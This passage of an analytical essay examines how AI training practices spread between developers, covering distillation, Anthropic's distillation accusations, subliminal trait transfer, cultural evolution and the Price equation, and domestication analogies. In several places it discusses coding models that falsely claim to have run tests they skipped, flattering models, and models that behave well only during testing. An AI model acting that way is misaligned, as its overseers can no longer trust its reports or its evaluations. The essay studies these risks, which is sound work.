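where p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher wrote. If the student gives that token a 10% chance, the loss is 2.3, and if training raises the chance to 50%, the loss falls to 0.7. Over millions of tokens, the student comes to write more like the teacher on similar prompts.

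In its older, stricter sense, distillation means training a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. Outsiders who use a closed model generally see only the text it produces. Epoch AI notes that people now apply the word loosely to training on text alone.

DeepSeek trained several smaller Qwen2.5 models on outputs from its reasoning model R1. Epoch AI estimates that this required about 4 billion tokens of training data, compared with the trillions used in pretraining. The table gives each model's score on AIME (competition maths), MATH (an easier set of competition problems) and GPQA (difficult science questions). The sizes count only the parameters a model uses for each token.

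| Model | Parameters in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student is less than five points behind its teacher on MATH, but 24 points behind on AIME and 22 on GPQA. A developer who tested only on MATH would conclude that the student had learned nearly everything. User preferences can also mislead. People comparing answers side by side preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, yet OpenAI's "mini" models, which Epoch AI treats as distilled from the larger ones, often do worse at recalling facts.

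### Anthropic's accusations of large-scale copying

Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distilling a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of service. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

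Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and says the companies went through resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. The requests focused on coding, the use of software tools and step-by-step reasoning. Some of DeepSeek's prompts gave Claude a completed answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led there, which would produce training examples for a reasoning model. Others had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. DeepSeek could use those grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, and so copy Claude's standards for a good answer as well as its answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

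This is one company's account of its competitors. Anthropic says it identified them with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies, but its post includes no records that outsiders could check. Anthropic also uses the episode to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

The totals do not show how much the copying helped. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, roughly 25 times the amount needed to distil R1. It thinks this much data would plausibly make a meaningful improvement to a model's later training. But a student model trained on reasoning examples learns only from another model's solutions, so Epoch AI expects that a developer who wants broad reasoning ability will still have to train the model on its own attempts through reinforcement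 learning.

### Can a student inherit traits that the answers do not show?

A developer who trains a model on a flattering teacher model's answers can expect the student to flatter more, because the flattery is in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model picked up another model's preferences even from text that had no visible connection with them, an effect they called subliminal learning.

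Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and asked it to continue sequences of random three-digit numbers. They filtered out every reply containing anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining replies and asked it 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, 100 times each. In one version with wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training.

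Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passed from teacher to student only when the two shared a base model. One proposed explanation is that the numbers and the animal are linked inside the network. The teacher's preference for wolves makes certain digits slightly more likely, and training the student to produce those digits also makes it more likely to prefer wolves. Another model's parameters would link different things, so the same numbers would not have this effect. If this is right, a company that trains its own base model on Claude's answers runs little risk of passing on hidden traits of this kind. The risk is greater when a company uses one version of its model to train another version built on the same base.

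Nief and colleagues also found that the effect was fragile. They had fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that saves computation by keeping the original parameters fixed and training a small addition to them. For a grid of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters, an addition of rank 8 has 64,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16 million, and a higher rank means more. The preference for wolves was strongest at rank 32 and close to its original level at ranks 4 and 512. It disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's question. The rank-32 student mentioned wolves 50.4% of the time when training and testing used the same system prompt, but 12.9% of the time when the test had no system prompt.

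These results make subliminal learning an unlikely way for harmful traits to spread between companies, but do not rule it out within one. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models. For most developers, traits visible in a teacher model's answers are the greater concern, because a filter that checks only whether answers are correct will let flattery or false confidence through.

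### Imitation without access

Sometimes a developer benefits just from knowing that a rival's approach has worked, because it can then put people and chips into that approach without fearing a dead end. Epoch AI compares this with the four-minute mile, which more runners achieved once one had shown it was possible. GPT-3 had this effect on Google and DeepMind. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, with limited public information. Epoch AI roughly estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing OpenAI had used for o1, but it calls the o1 figure speculative.

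None of these cases isolates the effect of knowing that something is possible. The imitators also had published papers to read, and some had colleagues who had worked for the company they were imitating. A rival also learns little about how to repeat a success from knowing that it happened. The rival still has to find out which details matter, and then needs perhaps three months for a new training run, during which the leader makes further progress.

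Epoch AI asks whether copying lets smaller developers keep up with larger ones. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Copying helps smaller developers catch up only if they gain more from it than larger ones do. Epoch AI doubts that they gain much more from hiring and imitation, because large companies also read their rivals' papers and hire their staff, and they pay better. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Distillation does favour developers that are behind. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that it reduces the computing needed for broadly similar abilities several times over, but probably not tenfold. This estimate could easily be wrong, because the evidence is thin and comes from studies that measured different things.

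### What each channel carries

Suppose a developer finds that rewarding its coding model for passing tests also teaches the model to claim it ran tests it skipped. The developer adds a penalty for false claims, and the problem mostly goes away.

Suppose a developer finds that rewarding a coding model for passing tests leads it to make false claims, and adds a penalty that makes them rare. If the developer publishes the recipe, others learn the penalty and, if the paper is good, the reason for it. If it releases the model's parameters, others get a model that seldom makes false claims, but they may not know that this was ever a problem. An engineer who moves to a rival can bring the penalty, the reason for it and the knowledge that three other penalties failed. A competitor that distils the model trains on mostly honest answers, which don't reveal the fault in the original reward. If that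 competitor then runs its own reinforcement learning and rewards only passing tests, its model may start making false claims again. A developer that tries to match the model knowing only its high coding score may rediscover both the reward and its fault.

Developers therefore learn the reason for a precaution mainly from staff who change jobs and from careful papers, while distillation and imitation pass on results without the reason. A developer who does not know why a rule exists is more likely to drop it when it lowers a benchmark score by a point.

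## Practice choice as cultural evolution

Researchers in cultural evolution study how tools, words, recipes and other learned things change as people copy them from one another. In the 1970s and 1980s, they began to model this process with equations borrowed from genetics. The theory helps to work out when AI developers would also make their models safer by copying whatever training practices perform well.

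### Conference papers as generations

Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, apply evolutionary ideas to deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Researchers usually explain a method's success by how it works. Kaznatcheev and Kording also want to explain how the method came about. They use caffeine as an analogy. Caffeine keeps people awake because it resembles a substance in the brain, which would be an astonishing coincidence if its 24 atoms had been arranged at random. The coffee plant evolved it as a defence against insects, whose brain chemistry is partly the same as ours.

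They treat each year's papers from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, as one generation. The papers use different methods (variation), and researchers take many of these methods from earlier papers (inheritance). Some methods then appear in more papers each year while others disappear (differential survival). Biologists regard these three properties as the ingredients of evolution by natural selection, and a population doesn't have to be alive to have them.

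One of Kaznatcheev and Kording's examples is the activation function, a small calculation that each unit of a network applies to its input. Older networks often used tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Later ones more often used ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. A common reason for preferring ReLU is that tanh is almost flat for large inputs. At an input of 3 its slope is about 0.01, so a correction passed back through that unit during training shrinks to about a hundredth of its size, and almost vanishes after a few such layers. ReLU's slope is 1 for every positive input, so it does not shrink corrections this way. This explains how ReLU helps, while the evolutionary explanation for its spread is that papers using it did well and later authors copied them. Kaznatcheev and Kording illustrate the change with a diagram and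 did not measure it by counting papers.

Kaznatcheev and Kording argue that a deep learning method contains information from two sources, the training data and the field's past experience of what worked. This helps to explain why deep learning does very well in practice, even though mathematicians have proved that no learning method beats the others across all possible problems. In their view, researchers have spent decades keeping the methods that suit the problems people actually have.

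However, researchers can only keep what they notice and reward, and Kaznatcheev and Kording leave open what pressures benchmarks and community standards create. They are also unsure what gets inherited, though they think it is more complicated than a paper's code or text. It is also unclear whether to treat papers or scientists as the evolving population, since scientists may learn a way of working early on and mostly write similar papers afterward. Their remarks on society concern bias and inequality in the field, and they make no claim about whether the field's evolution makes AI systems safer.

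### Changes that do not break the rest

If most changes to a method broke it, developers would have little to choose from. The parts of a neural network have to fit together, so changing one part can break the network unless someone adjusts another to match. Kaznatcheev and Kording use a term from biology, "deconstraint", for anything that makes the matching adjustment automatically. For example, blood vessels grow in response to signals from tissue that needs oxygen, so a mutation that enlarges a muscle does not require another mutation to supply it with blood.

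Their clearest example from AI is automatic differentiation. Training requires calculating the loss, which measures the model's error, and the gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which to change each parameter. If a model predicts y as ax and the loss is (y − ax)², the gradient for a is −2x(y − ax). Changing the loss to (y − ax)⁴ changes the gradient to −4x(y − ax)³. When Kording built neural networks in 2002, he worked out gradients by hand and coded them separately from the loss, and a mismatch between the two would probably make the model useless. By 2022, Kaznatcheev could write only the loss and let software calculate the gradient. Programs that search for good settings, such as the size of each training step, automate another such task.

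Deconstraints make tinkering more likely to produce something that works, which may be one reason the field has moved so fast. A team that wants to try a variant of GRPO can edit a few lines and start training. But the software only ensures that the parts run together. The length division that made GRPO's wrong answers longer ran without an error, and a reward that taught a model to mislead its users would also run without one.

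### Copying scores, prestige and the majority

A developer might copy a practice because it scores well, because a respected company uses it, or because nearly everyone does. *Formalising prestige bias*, a paper on mathematical models of copying, calls these trait-based, demonstrator-based and frequency-dependent learning.

A developer who wants to copy what scores well needs to test the practice itself, such as with an ablation. Copying whoever is winning takes less work. *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics* calls this success bias, and gives the example of learning to fish or hunt from people who are good at it. But a winner does many things, and only some of them help. A company might lead a benchmark because of its data, while its rivals copy its reward formula. The same paper describes a tournament between learning strategies in which most of the winners combined copying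 successful individuals with finding things out for themselves. Success-biased copying alone was not enough to win, even with an accurate measure of success. By that standard, a developer is right to run its own ablation after borrowing a recipe.

Prestige is further removed from the evidence, because it is the attention someone already gets from other people. Lewens (2024), in *Cultural selection*, compares it with choosing a cello teacher. A beginner cannot tell who teaches well and so chooses a teacher who is in demand, which works as long as other students leave the bad teachers. Lewens also describes an online quiz in which Brand and colleagues let volunteers copy one another's answers. Volunteers who could see who had answered correctly ignored who had been copied most. They relied on popularity only when they could not see scores and the rules made popularity a sign of earlier correct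 answers. In another experiment, volunteers consulted prestigious people on subjects far from those people's proven strengths only when no other information was available.

AI developers can easily look up how well a training recipe did at maths or code, but they can rarely find out how often models trained with it deceive people. They may then assume that a company with excellent maths scores has also made good choices about honesty. Prestige probably played some part in GRPO's spread, since many teams adopted it after DeepSeek used it for R1.

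Copying the majority can also be sensible. Lewens gives the example of a new gardener deciding whether to grow tomatoes in a greenhouse. If the neighbours have all experimented for themselves, their most common choice is probably a good one, even though any of them could be wrong. Suppose five teams each compare two recipes, and each has an 80% chance of picking the better one, about the rate Magnusson and colleagues found for small trials. If the teams' mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. If four teams copy the fifth, all five will agree, but they will be right only 80% of the time. An outsider who counts users cannot tell whether the teams tested the recipes themselves or copied another team.

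Among AI developers, copying the majority often means accepting the default in a software library. A flaw such as the length division can reach many teams that way. Lewens describes a model by Henrich and Boyd in which a preference for the majority's choice keeps a common practice common even when individuals make mistakes copying it. This protects both good and bad practices from being lost by accident.

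Close contact between developers can make early mistakes harder to undo. *The Cultural Evolution of Science* (Wu, O'Connor and Smaldino, 2022) reviews a model by Zollman in which scientists try to find out which of two options succeeds more often, learning from their own trials and from those of the colleagues they are connected to. Communities with fewer connections are more likely to settle on the better option, though they take longer. In a tightly connected community, a run of misleading results reaches everyone, and they may all abandon the better option before anyone has tested it enough. AI developers share papers, libraries and staff, so they should be more exposed to this risk than researchers who work in isolation.

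### Practices that work for unknown reasons

People can copy a practice in any of these ways without knowing why it works. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) argues that machine learning papers often leave unclear why their methods work. Researchers propose several changes at once and report a better score without testing the changes separately. Sometimes one change accounts for the whole gain, but readers conclude that they need all of them. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that reviewers encourage this by favouring new and complicated methods over careful tuning.

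Melis and colleagues studied a series of published improvements that their inventors had credited to new network designs. They found that most of the improvement came from better-chosen settings, so developers who had copied the new designs had copied the wrong thing. When the designs were compared on equal terms, the standard LSTM, a design for processing text that had hardly changed since 1997, performed best.

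A method can also spread with a mistaken explanation of why it works. Batch normalisation rescales the numbers that pass between a network's layers during training. Its inventors claimed that it works by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the change in each layer's inputs as earlier layers learn. They never specified how to measure the shift, and later work suggested that the explanation may be wrong. Other researchers nevertheless repeated it as established fact. The paper that introduced Adam, the forerunner of AdamW, included an incorrect mathematical proof about the method's behaviour, but the method worked well in practice.

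If a developer cares only about performance, copying an unnecessary step usually wastes little more than computing time. But a step that adds nothing to the score may still make the model less safe. Suppose a recipe combines three changes. The first raises a model's coding score by four points, the second lowers it by one, and the third has no effect on the score but makes the model more likely to claim that it ran tests it skipped. The recipe raises the score by three points overall, so other developers copy all of it. Biologists call the equivalent process hitchhiking, in which a gene becomes common because it lies close to a useful one on the same chromosome.

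A team could remove each change in turn and retrain, which would take three more runs. It would learn that it should drop the second change, but it would find the problem with the last one only if it also checked whether the model told the truth. Lipton and Steinhardt warn that ablations are not always enough to understand a method and can require too much compute.

### Design and selection

Many people object to this comparison because mutations are random, whereas engineers have reasons to expect that one idea will work better than another. Kaznatcheev and Kording agree that new ideas in deep learning are not random, but reply that the changes evolution works with in animals are not simply random either. A mutation in DNA may be random, but it affects the body only through the animal's development, which earlier evolution has shaped so that the parts adjust to one another. Deconstraints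 do the same for neural networks. Lewens quotes a more direct reply from Henrich, Boyd and Richerson, who say that selection needs only inherited differences that affect survival or copying, whether or not they arose at random.

These replies show that selection can act on things people design, but not how much of the improvement comes from selection. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, distinguishes cultural selection, in which people copy some variants more than others, from biased transformation, in which people change what they copy in a consistent direction. He simulated a population whose members started with values of about 10 on a scale that ran to 100. In one version, they tended to copy whoever had the highest value and made small random errors. In another, they copied someone at random and then tended to improve on what they had copied. In both versions,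 the population reached the top of the scale.

The spread of a practice is therefore weak evidence of selection. ReLU might have replaced tanh because authors copied successful papers, or because many engineers independently noticed the same weakness in tanh and fixed it. Mesoudi thinks detailed histories and laboratory experiments offer the best chance of telling the two processes apart.

Lewens doubts that selection is necessary for this kind of cumulative improvement. In 1875 Thomas Edison received a translated report on the German inventor Philipp Reis's telephone, and quickly sketched alternatives that drew on his own earlier work and on other people's devices. Each design built on the last, without many inventors copying some telephones more than others. DeepSeek improved R1-Zero in a similar way, by fixing faults it had noticed in the model.

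Lewens still thinks selection can contribute, because the more people use a fairly good design, the more chances there are for someone to find a better one. In the same way, GRPO's popularity exposed many teams to its formula, and some of them found faults in it and proposed fixes.

Whether design or selection is at work matters a good deal for safety. Designers can deliberately remove only the harms they know about, but selection can make a harm more or less common without anyone knowing it exists.

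### The Price equation

In the early 1970s George Price published an equation that separates these two sources of change. To apply it here, let z be a recipe's harm rate, the percentage of sessions in which a model trained with it does something harmful, deceptive or unauthorised. Let w be the number of copies, meaning how many teams in the next round take their recipe from a given team in this one. A team that keeps its own recipe counts as one copy. Then

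change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

The symbol w̄ is the average number of copies. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of copies and harm, which is positive if more harmful recipes get more copies and negative if they get fewer. Δz is the change in a recipe's harm rate when the next team adopts it, and E is the average over all present teams. Multiplying by w gives more weight to changes in recipes that many teams copy.

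The average harm rate changes partly because teams copy some recipes more than others, and partly because the recipes change as they are passed on. *Price's equation made clear* calls the first part selection and everything else transmission. The Price equation applies to learning and culture as well as genes, as *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* points out, because it follows from arithmetic alone. The new mean is E(w(z + Δz)) / w̄. Subtracting the old mean, z̄, leaves (E(wz) − w̄z̄) / w̄ plus E(wΔz) / w̄, and E(wz) − w̄z̄ is the covariance of w and z.

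Suppose half of all teams use recipe A, which has a harm rate of 8%, and half use recipe B, which has a rate of 4%, so the mean is 6%. A scores better on benchmarks, so each team using A leads to 1.5 teams using it in the next round, while each team using B leads to only 0.5. The average number of these copies is 1. A's harm rate is two points above the mean and its number of copies is 0.5 above, while B is below by the same amounts. The covariance between harm rate and copies is the average of 2 × 0.5 and (−2) × (−0.5), which is 1. This equals the rise in the mean harm rate, from 6% to 7%, now that three-quarters of teams use A.

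If the same thing happens again, A's share grows to 90% and the mean rises to 7.6%. Selection alone can never raise the mean above 8%, because it only changes the mixture of existing recipes. The mean could go higher only if someone invented a recipe worse than A or made A more harmful.

Suppose the teams adopting A notice the problem and cut its harm rate by two points. A still gets 1.5 copies, so selection still adds one point. The transmission term is the average of 1.5 × (−2) for A and 0.5 × 0 for B, or −1.5 points. The mean harm rate falls to 5.5% even though developers prefer the more harmful recipe. A cut of less than about 1.3 points would not have offset A's spread.

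Suppose instead that nobody repairs anything, but the harm is visible and deters other teams. A's copies fall to 0.9 and B's rise to 1.1. The covariance is now −0.2, and the mean falls to 5.8%.

| | Copies of A | Copies of B | Effect of selection | Effect of repair | New mean harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers see only scores | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1 point | none | 7% |
| Adopters also repair A | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1 point | −1.5 points | 5.5% |
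| Developers see the harm, no repair | 0.9 | 1.1 | −0.2 points | none | 5.8% |

The example simplifies real life by assuming that every team takes its recipe from one earlier team. This assumption can fail badly. Lewens imagines people who look at a popular inventor's poor gadget, decide they can do better, and all end up building something like the gadget of an inventor nobody has heard of. It makes little sense to call their gadgets copies of either. AI developers also combine ideas from many sources. Someone who removes both divisions from GRPO could count as repairing GRPO or as introducing a rival to it. This choice affects how the change in harm is split between selection and transmission, but not the total.

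Mesoudi adds that the second term can include changes in a practice's surroundings as well as changes to the practice. A recipe's harm rate might rise because customers have given its models access to their email, even if the training hasn't changed.

### When selection tracks safety

The example leads to the conditional view that selection favors safety only to the extent that safety affects what developers copy. A harm that nobody measures can still become rarer, but only if the less harmful recipes happen to do better on something developers measure.

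Safety also has to affect copying strongly enough for selection to reduce harm. In the example, better scores give A 1.5 copies and B 0.5. Suppose developers also dislike harm, so that a recipe loses k copies for each point of harm above the average and gains k for each point below it. A then gets 1.5 − 2k copies and B gets 0.5 + 2k. If k is 0.1, A still gets 1.3 copies to B's 0.7, and the mean harm rate rises to 6.6%. If k is 0.25, each gets one copy and the mean stays the same. If k is 0.3, A gets 0.9 copies and B gets 1.1, as in the earlier case, and the mean falls to 5.8%. The field can therefore become more harmful even if every developer prefers safer recipes, other things being equal.

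More generally, suppose that each extra point of benchmark score, s, earns a recipe b copies and each extra point of harm costs it k. Then

Cov(w, z) = b Cov(s, z) − k Var(z)

where Var(z) is the variance of the harm rate, a measure of how much it differs between recipes. The first part depends on whether high-scoring recipes also tend to be harmful. The second depends on how strongly developers avoid harm. Optimists who compare AI development with domestication expect developers to avoid harmful recipes much as breeders avoid vicious animals, while pessimists point to a model of science in which careless laboratories publish more and so spread their methods. The theory of cultural evolution is compatible with both. It shows what someone would have to measure to decide between them.

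The formula also shows why it is a problem if every developer uses the same recipe. There are then no differences in harm to select on, so both parts are zero and developers cannot lower the harm rate by choosing among existing recipes. The rate can still fall if someone repairs the recipe or invents a safer one.

Lewens describes a case outside AI in which a practice people preferred for another reason made them safer. Tukanoan people in north-west Amazonia make bread from bitter manioc, a root containing chemicals that release cyanide. They grate and wash the root, and ideally leave the starch and fibre to stand for 48 hours before baking. Bread made this way contains 3.2% of the poison in the raw root, compared with 7.4% after 24 hours and 7.6% with no wait. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that women wait because their mothers did. In his view, people could hardly have discovered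 the benefit themselves, because the bitter taste is gone before the wait ends and slow cyanide poisoning takes years to show.

Lewens replies that this does not explain why anyone began to wait or why others copied her. He thinks the likely reason is taste, because the mixture ferments during the 48 hours, and fermentation gives the bread the sour flavour and open texture that Tukanoan people prize. They may also have had some evidence of the danger, since one woman told a researcher that freshly grated manioc could kill chickens. But if Lewens is right, the bread became safer mainly because the process that removes the poison also produces the taste people like. Many other communities that eat bitter manioc process it less effectively and suffer chronic illness as a result.

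Lewens attributes this only partly to luck. A liking for fermented food is probably millions of years old, and may have lasted because fermentation makes food safer and more nourishing. People who rate a model's answers have no comparable history behind their preferences.

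## The case that selection favours safer practices

The Tukanoan cooks may have made their bread safer without meaning to. Optimists about AI think developers are in a better position, because they deliberately choose which models to build and sell. The strongest version of this argument is an analogy between developers and dog breeders.

### Wild animals, dogs and AI models

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply to Dan Hendrycks's argument that competition will produce selfish, power-seeking AI systems. They agree that AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differential survival. But dogs meet the same conditions, and most dogs are gentle, because people kill or refuse to breed dogs that attack them. Knowing that selection is at work is therefore not enough to predict which traits will spread.

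To explain the difference, Boudry and Friederich use an idea from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who grades evolving populations by how closely they resemble the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution. Wild animals are a clear case because they inherit their traits from their parents, with small random changes, and nobody decides which of them breed. AI developers borrow from many sources at once, make large planned changes and have some idea what each change will do.

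The most important scale, in their view, runs from blind to guided selection. At the blind end, whatever survives and reproduces becomes common, so animals tend to evolve a drive to protect themselves and take resources from others. At the guided end, someone chooses which individuals reproduce, and the population comes to have the traits that person wants. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most choose their own mates. AI systems are close to the guided end. People at OpenAI decided to build GPT-5; it did not arise from GPT-4 copying itself and competing with other models.

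An AI system that copied itself without supervision, as a computer virus does, would be like a domestic animal that had gone feral. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection among such systems could be very dangerous.

Their argument is about AI systems, but it also applies to training practices. A developer judges a recipe by the models it produces, and has a reason to change it if those models frighten customers. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025), a shorter version of the argument for general readers, gives the examples of chatbots that encourage suicide or urge a journalist to leave his or her spouse. Companies move quickly to stop such behaviour, and some have made their models so cautious that users complain of boredom. In the terms of the Price equation, a recipe is copied much less if its models do visible harm.

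Boudry and Friederich warn that a domesticated AI system can still be dangerous, since an army could breed systems to kill, just as people have bred some dogs to be vicious. They conclude only that competition need not make AI systems selfish or hungry for power. A model that flatters its users or invents its sources has neither trait, and a developer could produce one by carefully breeding for models that people like.

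### What a breeder cannot see

A developer who picks training recipes by benchmark scores and user ratings can select only for traits that those measures detect. Charles Darwin noticed the same limitation in selection by people. "Man can act only on external and visible characters," he wrote, whereas nature can act on every internal organ.

Boudry and Friederich note that plant breeders have sometimes produced poisonous potatoes because a dormant gene became active again. They use the example to show that people bred plants and animals for centuries without understanding inheritance, and that this ignorance did not make the results selfish. That seems right, but a poisonous potato is harmful without being selfish. It resembles the coding recipe whose models made false claims that nobody had measured. The potato's harm is easier to notice, because people fall ill soon after eating it, whereas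 a user may never learn that a model skipped a test it claimed to have run.

The problem is worse if the model knows what its developers are looking for. A model with aims of its own could behave well during testing so that the developer keeps it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument is circular, because the model must already be selfish before it has a reason to hide its selfishness. For natural selection to produce that selfishness, it would have to build up over many generations of models without the designers noticing and selecting against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this. They leave aside deception that arises by means other than natural selection.

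The origin of the deception makes no difference to a developer comparing two recipes, though. A recipe whose model behaves well only during tests gets the same safety score as one whose model always behaves well. The reply gives a reason to think one route to deception is less likely, but it does not show that selection would remove deception that arose another way.

Some optimists compare a single training run to breeding, and think developers have better tools than breeders. A breeder has to wait for a useful mutation and can choose only among the animals that are born. Training adjusts all of a model's parameters in the direction that improves its answers, so it can weaken an unwanted behaviour directly. Developers also choose the training data and which behaviour earns a reward. Parents have no such control over a child, whose brain may reward bullying or cheating whatever the parents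 do.

Selective breeding is cruder than AI training, yet it seems to have worked fairly well on dogs. Boudry notes, however, that after thousands of years they still sometimes bite and resist going to the vet. Because training is more precise, mistakes in what it rewards also have a stronger effect. If it rewards answers that users like, it will produce flattery faster than any breeder could produce a comparable trait in dogs.

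### Why flying became safer

Customers can also select for safety. Flying has become much safer even though airlines compete hard. Boudry and Friederich attribute this partly to passengers, who care more about safety than about anything else an airline offers. Airlines therefore publish their safety records and investigate accidents thoroughly. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, serious security failures came to light, and the expensive legal settlements that followed contributed to the company's bankruptcy.

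Their other example is nuclear power, which became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, even counting its accidents. Early critics had predicted that competition between operators would weaken safety standards.

Neither example shows what buyers can do alone. Boudry and Friederich also credit aviation's record to advances in physics and engineering and to national and international regulation, and they include liability law among the pressures that can keep a technology safe. Boudry thinks the main cause of nuclear power's safety, apart from the technology itself, was public fear of radiation, which led to strict rules. Few people buying electricity choose the reactor it comes from, so nuclear power provides little evidence that customers select for safety. It does provide evidence that a technology can become safer when the public fears it and governments regulate it.

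Aviation also has an advantage that AI mostly lacks, because every airline can learn from one airline's accident. A crash is public, its victims are usually customers, and official investigators publish what caused it. When a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice, there may be no obvious accident to investigate. The person may not connect the advice with their illness, and other developers may never hear of the case.

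Boudry and Friederich discuss two more differences. First, AI has a much wider range of uses, so nobody can list in advance all the ways a general system might do damage, whereas reactor engineers can list specific failures, such as a loss of coolant, and design against each one. Second, engineers understand reactors and aircraft far better than they understand large neural networks. Boudry and Friederich accept that both differences could make AI harder to regulate, but reply that a system with many uses will also face many tests and rules, none of which would favour selfishness. However, more tests help only if a bad result can stop a launch, and when OpenAI released the update that made its model flatter users in April 2025, a bad result on its deception tests could not.

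### InstructGPT

RLHF is the best historical example of selection favouring a safer practice. Developers adopted it because it made models more useful, and it also reduced some harms. When asked to explain something to a child, GPT-3, a base model, might respond with a list of similar requests, because such lists are common online.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained the InstructGPT models from GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked answers from the models, mostly to requests that customers had sent to OpenAI. The company fine-tuned GPT-3 on the examples, then used the rankings for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

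Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time. For the largest model, reinforcement learning from human feedback used less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's pretraining. A developer who cared only about sales would have had good reason to copy the method.

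InstructGPT was also more truthful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, its answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. Without that request it had no advantage, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, it was more toxic than GPT-3. It did not improve significantly over GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

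The likely explanation is that the model had become better at doing what people asked. Most people who want a summary also want it to be accurate, and a contractor who has the original text can spot an invented detail and rank that answer lower. During training, OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. So the model became more truthful largely as part of becoming more useful, much as the Tukanoan bread may have become safer as part of becoming tastier. The same explanation covers the toxic answers, since a model that follows instructions better will also follow bad ones better.

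The example shows that one practice could improve both usefulness and safety under the conditions of 2022, but not how often this happens. The benefit also depended on raters noticing the faults, which becomes harder when models write long programs or answer questions beyond the raters' knowledge. The same kind of training can reward sycophancy when raters like answers that agree with them and do not check carefully whether those answers are right.

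### The power to test

Developers can find faults before customers do. *AI is easy to control*, an essay by Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, argues that AI systems are much easier to shape than people. A passage quoted in a critical reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, says that developers can run large numbers of experiments on a model and reset its memory each time, so they can repeat a test exactly without the model adapting to it. Developers also control everything the model is shown and can inspect and change every parameter. Pope and Belrose expect training to remove even a secret plan to kill people, because training would reuse the part of the network containing the plan for something that improves performance. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

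If they are right, developers can find and fix a harmful recipe before anyone copies it. The critical reply is that an easy solution can still go unused, for example because competitors are in a hurry or because someone wants an AI system that pursues a goal regardless of the consequences. So testing changes which practices spread only if developers run the tests and act on the results.

According to the reply, access to every parameter also does not amount to understanding. If a language model answers "apple" where one might expect "banana", finding a satisfying reason could take decades. The argument also depends on how today's language models work. A system that kept learning while in use would change with everything it read, so earlier test results might no longer apply to it. People can keep a secret wish for years without their brains overwriting it, and a system that learned more as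 people do might be able to keep one too.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) addresses the worry that AI abilities will jump and the methods that kept earlier systems safe will stop working. People who expect this "sharp left turn" often point to humans, who advanced very suddenly by the standards of evolution.

Pope argues that the jump came when people began teaching their children, because animals otherwise lose almost everything they have learned when they die. A human brain that makes two small adjustments a second makes more than a billion in 20 years. If culture passes on even one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns, knowledge builds up about 100,000 times as fast as it does through genes. AI developers have never lost learning on that scale, so Pope sees no similar untapped gain in AI. He accepts that AI could still advance quickly by helping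 with AI research or improving its own training data, but he expects both to leave room for experiments.

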